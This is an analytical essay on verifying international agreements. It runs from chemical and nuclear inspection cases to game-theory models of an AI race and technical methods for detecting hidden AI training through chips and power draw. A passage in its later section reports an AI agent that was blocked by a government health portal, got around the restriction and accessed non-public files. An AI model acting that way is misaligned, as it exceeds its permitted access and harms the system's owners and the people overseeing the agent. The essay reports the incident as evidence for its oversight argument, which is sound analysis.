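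The inspectors in Syria removed a large stockpile of chemical weapons, did not find out in time what the government had kept, and eventually identified who had carried out chemical attacks. The penalties were weak by comparison. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW investigation, and the main formal punishment by the convention's members was suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

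### From finding to response

North Korea shows even more clearly that detection isn't enough. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its nuclear samples didn't match its declaration, and in 1993 the agency reported it to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Better inspection could hardly have prevented the test, because other governments had known about the problem for more than a decade and could not agree on a response that worked.

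IAEA inspectors gather the evidence, but a board of 35 member states decides whether a country is non-compliant. Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, asks in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* how the board tells a violation from a minor reporting error, and why it did not report South Korea and Egypt to the Security Council after their cases arose in 2004 and 2005. He wanted the board to settle these questions openly. If governments are lenient towards their friends, other states may conclude that a country with the right allies can cheat safely.

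Governments can also have a less selfish reason for staying quiet. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising a violation can weaken the rule it broke. Other governments learn that cheating is more common than they thought, and the violator's neighbours may feel less safe and want weapons of their own. Enforcers who understand this publicise only some of the violations they find. A lack of public accusations is therefore poor evidence that inspectors have found nothing.

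### When inspectors lose access

In Iran, the response to suspected violations has left inspectors knowing less than before. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, describes how this happened. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The agency stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in September 2025, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

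A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead after a preliminary agreement to end the war, but they did not resume at the bombed sites. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. As of 19 November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

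The agency can't say what has happened to Iran's most sensitive material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate as 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, as of 13 June 2025. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. They still don't know exactly where the plant is. This doesn't prove that Iran has moved material into a weapons programme, but without access the agency can't rule it out.

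Iran's stated objections closely match the trade-off. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that Tehran refused to discuss inspections while the American president threatened further attacks. Tehran also asked the IAEA to keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme. The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief said on 29 November that the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks.

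Coe and Vaynman had noted a similar concern in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal provided for thorough monitoring of civilian plants but none at the military bases where inspectors might have picked up information useful for targeting. A government that expects to be bombed has good reason to hide the location of its uranium, and so does one building a weapon. Refusing inspectors is consistent with either motive, and the same ambiguity misled American officials about Iraq.

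Mutual inspection is just as easy to interrupt. The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases under New START during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* describes the extension as unconditional. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty allowed no second extension. When it expired in February 2026, its limits on deployed warheads lapsed, along with the rights to inspect bases and receive data.

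Each country can still count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. Counting the warheads on a missile from space is much harder, and inspectors used to do that on site. Satellites alone could therefore verify a limit on launchers, as they did under SALT I, but a limit on warheads probably requires inspectors at the bases.

Better inspection methods may not be enough to bring the two countries back to an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, treats whether adversaries are willing to negotiate as a question to settle before verification. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory would have been of little use if leaders had not wanted a deal.

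## What kind of cooperation problem frontier AI poses

Governments could make many agreements about frontier AI, and the theory predicts that who monitors each one will depend on the kind of agreement. The table covers four kinds: shared methods for testing AI systems, a channel for reporting incidents, a ban on particular uses, and a limit or pause on training (the computing process that produces a new model).

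| Agreement | Gain from secret cheating | How visible cheating is | Essential parties | Uncertainty about consequences | Monitor the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared test methods and technical standards** | Low | High | Few at first | Moderate | None, though a committee would help |
| **Incident-notification channel** | Moderate | Often low | Developers' home states and likely victims | High | Self-reports and complaints to a central office |
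| **Ban on specified uses** | Varies, high for some weapons | Preparation hidden, use sometimes visible | Many | Moderate | Central inspector, or complaints where victims can see |
| **Limit or pause on training** | Disputed | Partly hidden | Probably two | Very high | Strong inspection, probably mutual at first |

The ratings are judgements, so the last column applies the theory and doesn't test it.

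### Four agreements, four monitors

If two countries test AI systems differently, they can't compare results, and a developer that sells in both has to pay for testing twice. Each country may still push for the methods that suit its own companies. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies standard-setting as a coordination game, sometimes one in which each player prefers a different standard, as in the telephone problem. A country that secretly used another method would lose the benefit of comparable results, so there is little to inspect.

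The prediction changes if the agreement also requires developers to run the tests honestly, or to hold back a system that fails. A developer could save months by skipping a test, and foreign governments would see only the reported score. This problem is closer to airline safety oversight, for which states eventually accepted audits.

An incident channel depends on governments reporting accidents quickly. Suppose that reporting an accident does a government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and being caught concealing it does 30. The government is then better off concealing the accident unless the chance of exposure is above one in three. That chance may be high when an AI system damages something abroad and low when the accident stays inside a laboratory. Incidents also leave governments unsure what will happen next, and a central office could combine reports that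 mean little separately. C2 therefore supports an office that receives reports, even if it has no inspectors. If the channel is only a telephone line that governments may use when they like, they have made no commitment that needs checking.

Bans on uses of AI vary most. *GT-HarmBench* presents limits on drones that kill without human confirmation as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two rivals. Many states can buy or build drones, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether a human approved a strike. The temptation to cheat, the difficulty of detecting it and the number of states involved are all reasons to have a central inspector. But the inspector would have to examine military software, so states might refuse and end up with a ban without an inspector, like the one on biological weapons. If a banned use harms someone who can recognise it, investigating complaints may be enough.

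In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian versions are often identical and both are deeply integrated. They suggest that leading states and companies instead enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. These technical standards would have an enforcement problem, because a state could gain by disguising a military system as a civilian one.

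A limit on training needs the fewest countries to join. Most models of such an agreement assume two, usually the United States and China, and two rivals can inspect each other, as Washington and Moscow did. A central inspector becomes more likely if more countries learn to train the most capable systems, or if neither rival will admit the other's officials. How much inspection a limit needs depends on whether a country would gain by breaking it, and researchers disagree about whether it would.

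### Two views of the race

Much of the debate goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. If capability ranges from 0 to 1 and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses *s* = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 50%, although both teams would do better if both took full precautions.

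A limit on training has the same difficulty if a secret lead brings a decisive advantage. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that slows down for safety ends up less secure than if it had not, whatever its rival does. The paper argues that leaders will worry more about defeat by a rival than about AI with the wrong goals, because defeat is the more immediate threat. On this view, a limit on training is a Prisoner's Dilemma and needs strong inspection.

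Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all mental tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that anyone who believes this should fear the race to build it. A rival that saw defeat coming might attack first. The winner might lose control of a system capable of defeating a great power, and if it kept control, the few people in charge of the system could take over their own country. Each state would therefore rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

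Katzke and Futerman's payoff table appears to contain a slip. It gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the best choice in every case. Swapping the two numbers produces the game they describe.

| | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State 1 thinks State 2 will hold back with probability *r*, its expected payoff is 10*r* from holding back and 1 + *r* from racing, so it should hold back if *r* is at least 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be far from perfect, and with these payoffs it could be quite poor.

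In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control, so it builds. Restraint would look safer only if an inspector reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%.

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that countries face a trust dilemma. But they assign a higher value to mutual restraint partly because they expect deterrence and limited verification to work, so their argument can't show that countries could do without verification.

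### How beliefs about risk change the inspector's job

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) fits both views into one model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

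A country that accelerates alone improves its position in the race by

*g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

If *g* is larger than *c*, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country whose rival is accelerating bears the cost anyway.

The same payoffs determine how sure a country has to be that its rival will hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *r*, holding back is better than accelerating by *rc* − *g*, so *r* has to be at least *g*/*c*. Now suppose an inspector exposes secret acceleration with probability *t*, early enough for the rival to accelerate too and cancel the cheater's lead. Cheating on an honest partner then gains (1 − *t*)*g* and loses *c*, so it brings no net gain if *t* is at least 1 − *c*/*g*. The table uses invented values that make *g* equal to 20 (*A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.25).

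| Cost of acceleration (*c*) | Game | Confidence needed in the rival without an inspector | Timely detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | Prisoner's Dilemma | No confidence is enough | 75% |
| **10** | Prisoner's Dilemma | No confidence is enough | 50% |
| **25** | Trust dilemma | 80% | None |
| **40** | Trust dilemma | 50% | None |
| **200** | Trust dilemma | 10% | None |

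In the first two rows, the inspector has to make cheating unprofitable. In the other rows, neither country wants to cheat an honest partner, but each wants evidence that its partner is honest. An inspector is still useful when *c* is 25, because 80% is a lot of confidence to have in a rival. When *c* is 200, evidence from a country's own satellites and spies might be enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), adds the possibility that each country holds back whatever the other does. In its model, a safe win is worth 1, losing everything to a rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A racing country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the formulas give a race when *C* is below about 1.6 and a trust dilemma when it is between about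 1.6 and 8.9. Above that, each country holds back without needing an inspector. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The result that countries hold back on their own rests on the generous assumption that a country can pause and still win the race. If pausing meant stopping altogether, holding back alone would be much less attractive.

Their model also has cases where only one country needs watching. If one is well ahead and *C* is 2, for example, the leader may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the follower races because cutting corners is its only chance.

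A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, gives a simpler threshold. Suppose winning is worth *W*, doom is a loss of *D*, and whoever builds superintelligence has a chance *q* of causing doom. A country that builds alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is worse than a mutual pause, valued at zero, when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10% makes the game a trust dilemma.

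This threshold doesn't depend on the harm from losing the race, so fear of losing can't by itself turn the game into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the greater that harm, the more confident each side needs to be that the other will pause. Suppose *q* is 20%, *W* is 1 and *D* is 9. If the harm from losing is 1, a country should pause when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will. If the harm is 10, it has to be about 81% sure. A government that greatly fears losing may therefore demand thorough inspection even though it has no wish to cheat.

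A smaller prize would also reduce the temptation. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI is unlikely to remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. If a nuclear-armed country would still be safe from invasion after losing the race, *A* − *B* is smaller than advocates of racing assume.

It's hard to tell which game governments think they are in. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes as signs that leaders increasingly fear losing control. The LessWrong post adds that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have publicly put the risk at 10% or more. But company heads don't negotiate treaties, and a government can express concern without changing its plans. The fact that countries are racing doesn't show which game they think they are in either, because mutual racing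 is stable in both.

Governments may also disagree about the risk. If State 1 believes *c* is 40 and State 2 believes it is 10, State 1 would keep a bargain with a partner it half trusted, while State 2 would cheat unless it faced a 50% chance of timely detection. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rational states might trust each other largely because each knows the other has no reason to cheat. To know that, each must know what the other believes about the risk. Inspectors can't easily report what a government believes, so State 1 has reason to want inspection even if State 2 secretly shares its fears.

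### Finding a cheat in time

In the earlier repeated games, a victim could punish a cheat later. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI happens only once and ends the game. When they let the countries choose repeatedly, they find that the threat of future acceleration can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, until it does, mutual restraint leaves the countries better off than mutual acceleration. The threat weakens as AGI becomes more likely to arrive in each round.

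Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies how quickly an inspector would have to find a violation. In the paper's main example, each country receives 2.5 from a joint pause, 1 from a race and 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time. A cheat who is found in time gets only the 1 from racing. A detection chance of about 32% makes cheating worth no more than complying:

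0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

That is enough to deter a government that cares only about the average result. But a government that cheated would still succeed about 68% of the time, and a rival that couldn't survive one successful violation would want that chance to be lower.

The inspector's task also gets harder over time. Computing power continues to grow during a pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it waited two years. Inspectors then have less time to find the violation, so they need better monitoring, which costs more. After about 19 months, the two countries are no longer willing to pay for it. They would pay until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but wouldn't agree to the pause at all if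 it cost twice as much.

These dates come from illustrative numbers and aren't forecasts. Gan also assumes that reports are always true and leaves out the military secrets that inspection might reveal. As in the earlier model of reports, good monitoring need not come from a central body.

The terms of an agreement can also make an inspector's job easier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines which kind of agreement would least increase a country's chance of winning if it defected first. Inspectors could work more slowly if a country that broke the rules would need a year to get ahead rather than a month.

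Inspection could make disaster more likely if it revealed how capable each side was. In the two-team example modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% when each team learns its own capability, and is also about 67% when both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners, and so does one that knows its rival is close behind. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An inspector who reported only compliance, as Coe and Vaynman suggest, might avoid both problems.

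### What companies' conduct reveals

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching websites. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal blocked the agent's request for information, and the agent then got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public. Officials said they didn't believe it had reached any personal medical information.

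According to the Australian government, OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and reported it on 10 September, in a message to a general inbox at the agency that runs the portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported delays within the government as well.

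This is a problem for fire-alarm oversight, because the victim didn't notice the intrusion and the company didn't know what its own agent had done until August. A duty to report known incidents promptly would have shortened the time between discovery and disclosure, but to find the intrusion earlier, someone would have had to check the agent's activity. One incident can't show how common such delays are. This one became public only because OpenAI reported it, so any incidents that no one has found or disclosed are missing from the record.

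Outsiders also depend on companies for information about how quickly AI is taking over AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic voluntarily published its own estimate of how much of its research its AI leads. The estimate may be accurate, but other governments can't easily check it. They would want to know because a country whose AI was speeding up its research could get ahead sooner than you would expect from the size of its data centres.

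Both cases support the claim that important conduct in AI is hard to see from outside a company, and the Medicare case suggests that it can be hard to see from inside too. They are much weaker evidence of how states would behave under a treaty. Neither company was breaking a treaty, and nothing in either case suggests that a government ordered the company to hide anything. A government under a treaty might make its companies report faster and more fully than they now do voluntarily, or it might tell them to keep quiet about a violation that helped it against a rival.

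## What an inspector could observe of AI development

A limit on training restricts a computation, which nobody can see from outside the building where it runs. The hardware is easier to observe. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few manufacturers, sit in large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) therefore proposed an early verification scheme based on the chips. Software in each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how they produced those weights. Governments would also monitor the chip supply, so that nobody could secretly collect enough chips for a forbidden run.

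Shavit's proposed scheme left several technical problems for others to solve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task similarly, into checking the computing that states declare and searching for computing they don't. For a training limit, this division gives four steps.

| Step | What someone would observe | Who could do it | Access needed | Status in late 2026 |
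|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Locate chips and data centres** | Buildings, power supplies, sales records | States with satellites; chip-exporting countries | None for satellites; sellers' and buyers' records | Partly in use, for export controls |
| **Establish what the chips are running** | Electric current, chip readings, network traffic | Inspectors with their own equipment | Servers or the site's power supply | Demonstrated on single chips; only simulated for whole sites |
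| **Check declared training against the rule** | Training records, and samples re-run on trusted computers | Inspectors or a jointly trusted facility | Protected access to code, data and weights | Small pilots |
| **Look for undeclared sites** | Heat, power use, missing chips, insiders' reports | Intelligence agencies; an office that protects informants | None, or access to staff | Familiar methods, of unknown effectiveness here |

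### Locating chips and data centres

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10^26 operations. A US executive order temporarily required developers to report runs above this size (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*). A 90-day run at the limit would need about 32,000 chips if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would use 48 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes.

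Large data centres are hard to hide. An article in War on the Rocks points out that they and their power sources are visible from outside, and suggests that an agreement could then require operators to hand over logs of their computer use. But a satellite image doesn't show how many chips are inside a building or how powerful they are, so an inspector would also want records of who made, bought and installed them.

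Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, would create those records. As Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes it, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips.

The United States already does some of this to enforce its export controls. In November 2026 it began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The Chip Security Act would add location tracking for exported chips. A House committee has passed the bill, and the Senate has put a version into its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use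 Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

These controls show that a government can trace chips without an international inspector. However, American officials suspect a Singapore-based company of diverting advanced chips to China. The controls also apply only to American exports, so they don't cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself. Beijing is also unlikely to accept Washington's records as proof of American restraint.

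The records would have to be very accurate. If the world had 10 million AI chips and a register accounted for 99.5% of them, the missing 50,000 would be more than enough for the run in the example.

### Establishing what the chips are running

A data centre full of chips may be training a new model or running finished models for customers, which is called inference. Training repeats a cycle in which the chips process some data, work out how to correct the model, and then update its weights. This cycle affects how much power the chips draw.

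The easiest evidence to collect comes from the chips' own sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests a method that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature and power draw, taken once a second. The method doesn't need access to the developer's code, data or weights. It was about 98% accurate overall but caught only 43% of the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the training.

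Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out a more basic weakness, which is that the operator controls the software that reports these readings and could replay old ones while running something else. They instead clamped their own probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. From five-second recordings of 17 models and 25 other kinds of work, they could tell training, inference and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy.

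Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested a detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training in three cases and 48–88% in the fourth. Adding a test for the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised the last figure to at least 98%. But they designed that test with the fourth disguise in mind, so a new disguise might work better. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

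In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to detect undeclared work without having to anticipate how it might be disguised. His detector learned only what an H200 GPU's supply current looked like during declared work and flagged everything else. In a day of recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

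The detector depends on an honest recording of the declared work. Kimpson found that a small amount of training mixed into that recording could make the detector miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the operator make the recording, and later run some training themselves to check that the detector still detected it. They would also have to record every kind of work the site does, on several different days. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip, and the operator of a commercial data centre would have much more to declare.

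False alarms could become a serious problem at a larger scale. At Kimpson's rate, 32,000 chips with separate detectors would produce more than 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine the readings and investigate only patterns that appeared across many chips. Even a correct alarm would show only that a chip had done something undeclared, which might be a harmless change of plan. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation rather than directly to an accusation.

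Inspectors would need less access to meter a whole site's power supply. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results together, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector caught at least 87% of these runs, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, inspectors watching 100 sites would have a false alarm about every ten days.

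In small-scale tests, the same disguise required 93–267% more computing to train a model equally well. A government cheating this way would need about two to four times as many chips, which would make the programme easier to notice by other means. But all the power data came from a simulation, and other equipment whose power use followed a similar pattern would also set off the detector.

Newer training methods may be harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and then learns from the good ones, so much of the computing is ordinary inference. Neither of the two experiments with current probes included this kind of training.

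### Checking declared training against the rule

A developer may admit to training a model at a site but understate the size of the run. The inspector then has to estimate how many operations the chips performed. Power use is a poor guide to this because some operations take much more energy than others.

Say a site with the capacity for 100 operations declares 40, and each operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. An inspector who doesn't know the exact figure has to accept a total of up to 60 units. If the declared work used only 40, the operator could spend the other 20 on hidden work, enough for 20 operations, or 20% of the site's capacity. Re-running some of the declared work might show that each operation used no more than 1.1 units, which would reduce the room for hidden work to 4%.

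Kimpson et al. measured these ranges on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. In the worst case, an inspector with only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9% when the inspector could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions applied. On the 32,000-chip site, that still equals the computing capacity of about 1,900 chips.

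Re-running a sample also shows whether the training happened as declared. Suppose the operator divides the training records into 10,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. If the inspector re-runs 300 segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This would take about 3% as much computing as the original run. If the operator falsified just 0.1% of the segments, the chance would fall to 26%.

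The same program doesn't always produce the same result twice on AI chips, so an inspector who re-runs it has to allow for small differences. Baker and colleagues examine how to control these differences and how to detect data or code that an operator has designed to fool the inspector.

An inspector could use network traffic to check the records against what the site did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes installing equipment where the data centre connects to the outside world. The equipment would timestamp all traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if any of the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes.

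Engineers have begun to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot that combines network monitoring with re-running on one rack of H200s. It also describes a test site run by another firm, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification equipment and publishes its results, including failures. This is the builders' own account, and a frontier run would need far more racks than the pilot uses.

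### Looking for undeclared sites

Everything so far applies to sites that inspectors know about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests using infrared images to find others, because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. This should work best for a large site with no other source of heat. A steelworks or an ordinary data centre nearby would make the heat much less informative.

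A government could also split a run among smaller sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes, to be cautious, that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. Ten sites of 3,200 chips would each use less than 5 megawatts, so inspectors would have to rely more on records of missing chips.

People are another source of evidence. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. The other three are security features inside the chips, network monitors and physical sensors such as power meters. Suppose each person who knows about a secret programme has a 1% chance of reporting it. With 200 people, the chance that at least one of them will is 87%, while with 20 it is 18%. But a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely,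 so the real chance could be much lower.

### How long a threshold keeps its meaning

A limit on operations is useful only if operations are a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3 times to 60 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues (December 2025), gives one of the lower estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) technical governance team the same month, gives the highest. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the computing needed to match what an earlier model could do, which is the relevant measure if a cheat is trying to reproduce a known but forbidden capability.

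If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a run that needs *C* operations today will need *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. A limit of *L* operations stops preventing that run when the two are equal, which happens after

*t* = log(*C*/*L*) / log(*g*)

| Computing needed today for the forbidden capability | 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10 times the limit** | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
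| **100 times the limit** | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| **1,000 times the limit** | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

The parties could lower the limit as methods improve. To keep it equally strict, they would have to halve it about every 7.6 months if methods improve 3× a year, or every 3.6 months at 10× a year. If they revised it only once a year, it would be three or ten times too loose by the time of each revision.

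A lower limit is also harder to enforce. After two years, the run that needed 32,000 chips would need about 3,600 at the slower rate and 320 at the faster one. A site with 320 chips uses about half a megawatt and would hardly stand out in a satellite image. Baker and colleagues designed their layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. If progress is fast, the parties may have to either keep a limit that no longer prevents what they fear or inspect ordinary computer rooms.

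Progress might slow under an agreement, since researchers need computing power to test new methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. Restricting research would help preserve the threshold, but it would make the inspectors' job harder, because people can develop a new training method on a few chips or on paper.

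The number of training operations does not reflect every improvement in a model. Developers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or letting it compute for longer on each question. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could verify compliance with a technical rule perfectly and still not know whether the rule makes anyone safer.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

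Inspecting a training run directly would expose valuable information. A company can spend months producing a model's weights, and an inspector who copied them would have the finished model. Inspecting military computing could reveal what a government is planning. The transparency-security trade-off is therefore severe if inspectors have to look at the data themselves.

Harack and colleagues propose that both sides examine a small data centre and then use it for computations that keep the inputs private. Combined with re-running samples, this arrangement might work as follows.

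1. During training, the operator gives the inspector hashes of its code, data and regular snapshots of the weights. The hashes don't reveal the contents, but they stop the operator from substituting different files later.
2. The inspector picks segments of the run at random.
3. The operator sends the files for those segments, in encrypted form, to the jointly examined data centre.
4. The computers there check the files against the hashes, re-run the segments and report only whether they match the declaration and obey the rule.
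5. They then erase their memory.

The data centre would report only on compliance, like the inspector Coe and Vaynman suggest. This could ease the trade-off considerably for weights, code and data. But both governments would have to be sure that the computers had no hidden functions, and each would worry that the other had tampered with them. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems here, including how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and how to build server cases that show tampering.

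Sensors can leak secrets too. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies in which researchers recovered a model's structure, and even its weights, from a chip's physical emissions. Their own probe takes 10 million readings a second, and a government might reasonably suspect a rival of using such a device to spy. The simulated detector for whole sites needs only two readings a second from one meter, so it should reveal far less. If it works on real data centres, inspectors could learn a lot about compliance with a fairly small risk to security.

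Under an agreement that requires counting chips, each side would still learn how much computing the other has and roughly where it is, which would help anyone planning sabotage or an air strike. Satellites already reveal part of this for large civilian sites, but not for chips inside a military base.

If an agreement exempts military sites, a government can move a forbidden run to a base, but including them means placing inspectors' equipment next to computers that handle state secrets. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, and they designed their proposals assuming that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They expect little success in regulating AI inside weapons, even after five years of preparation.

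### Readiness and cost

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. If that effort had begun immediately, the system would be ready in mid-2030. By then, a training run at a computing limit fixed in 2025 would be equivalent to a 2025 run at 243 times that limit if training efficiency improved 3× a year, or 100,000 times if it improved 10× a year.

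Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the layers that depend on chips and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The 2026 tests are part of that progress, but they used single chips or simulations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also describes the available methods as varying in maturity and discusses how the two countries could develop equipment that both trust.

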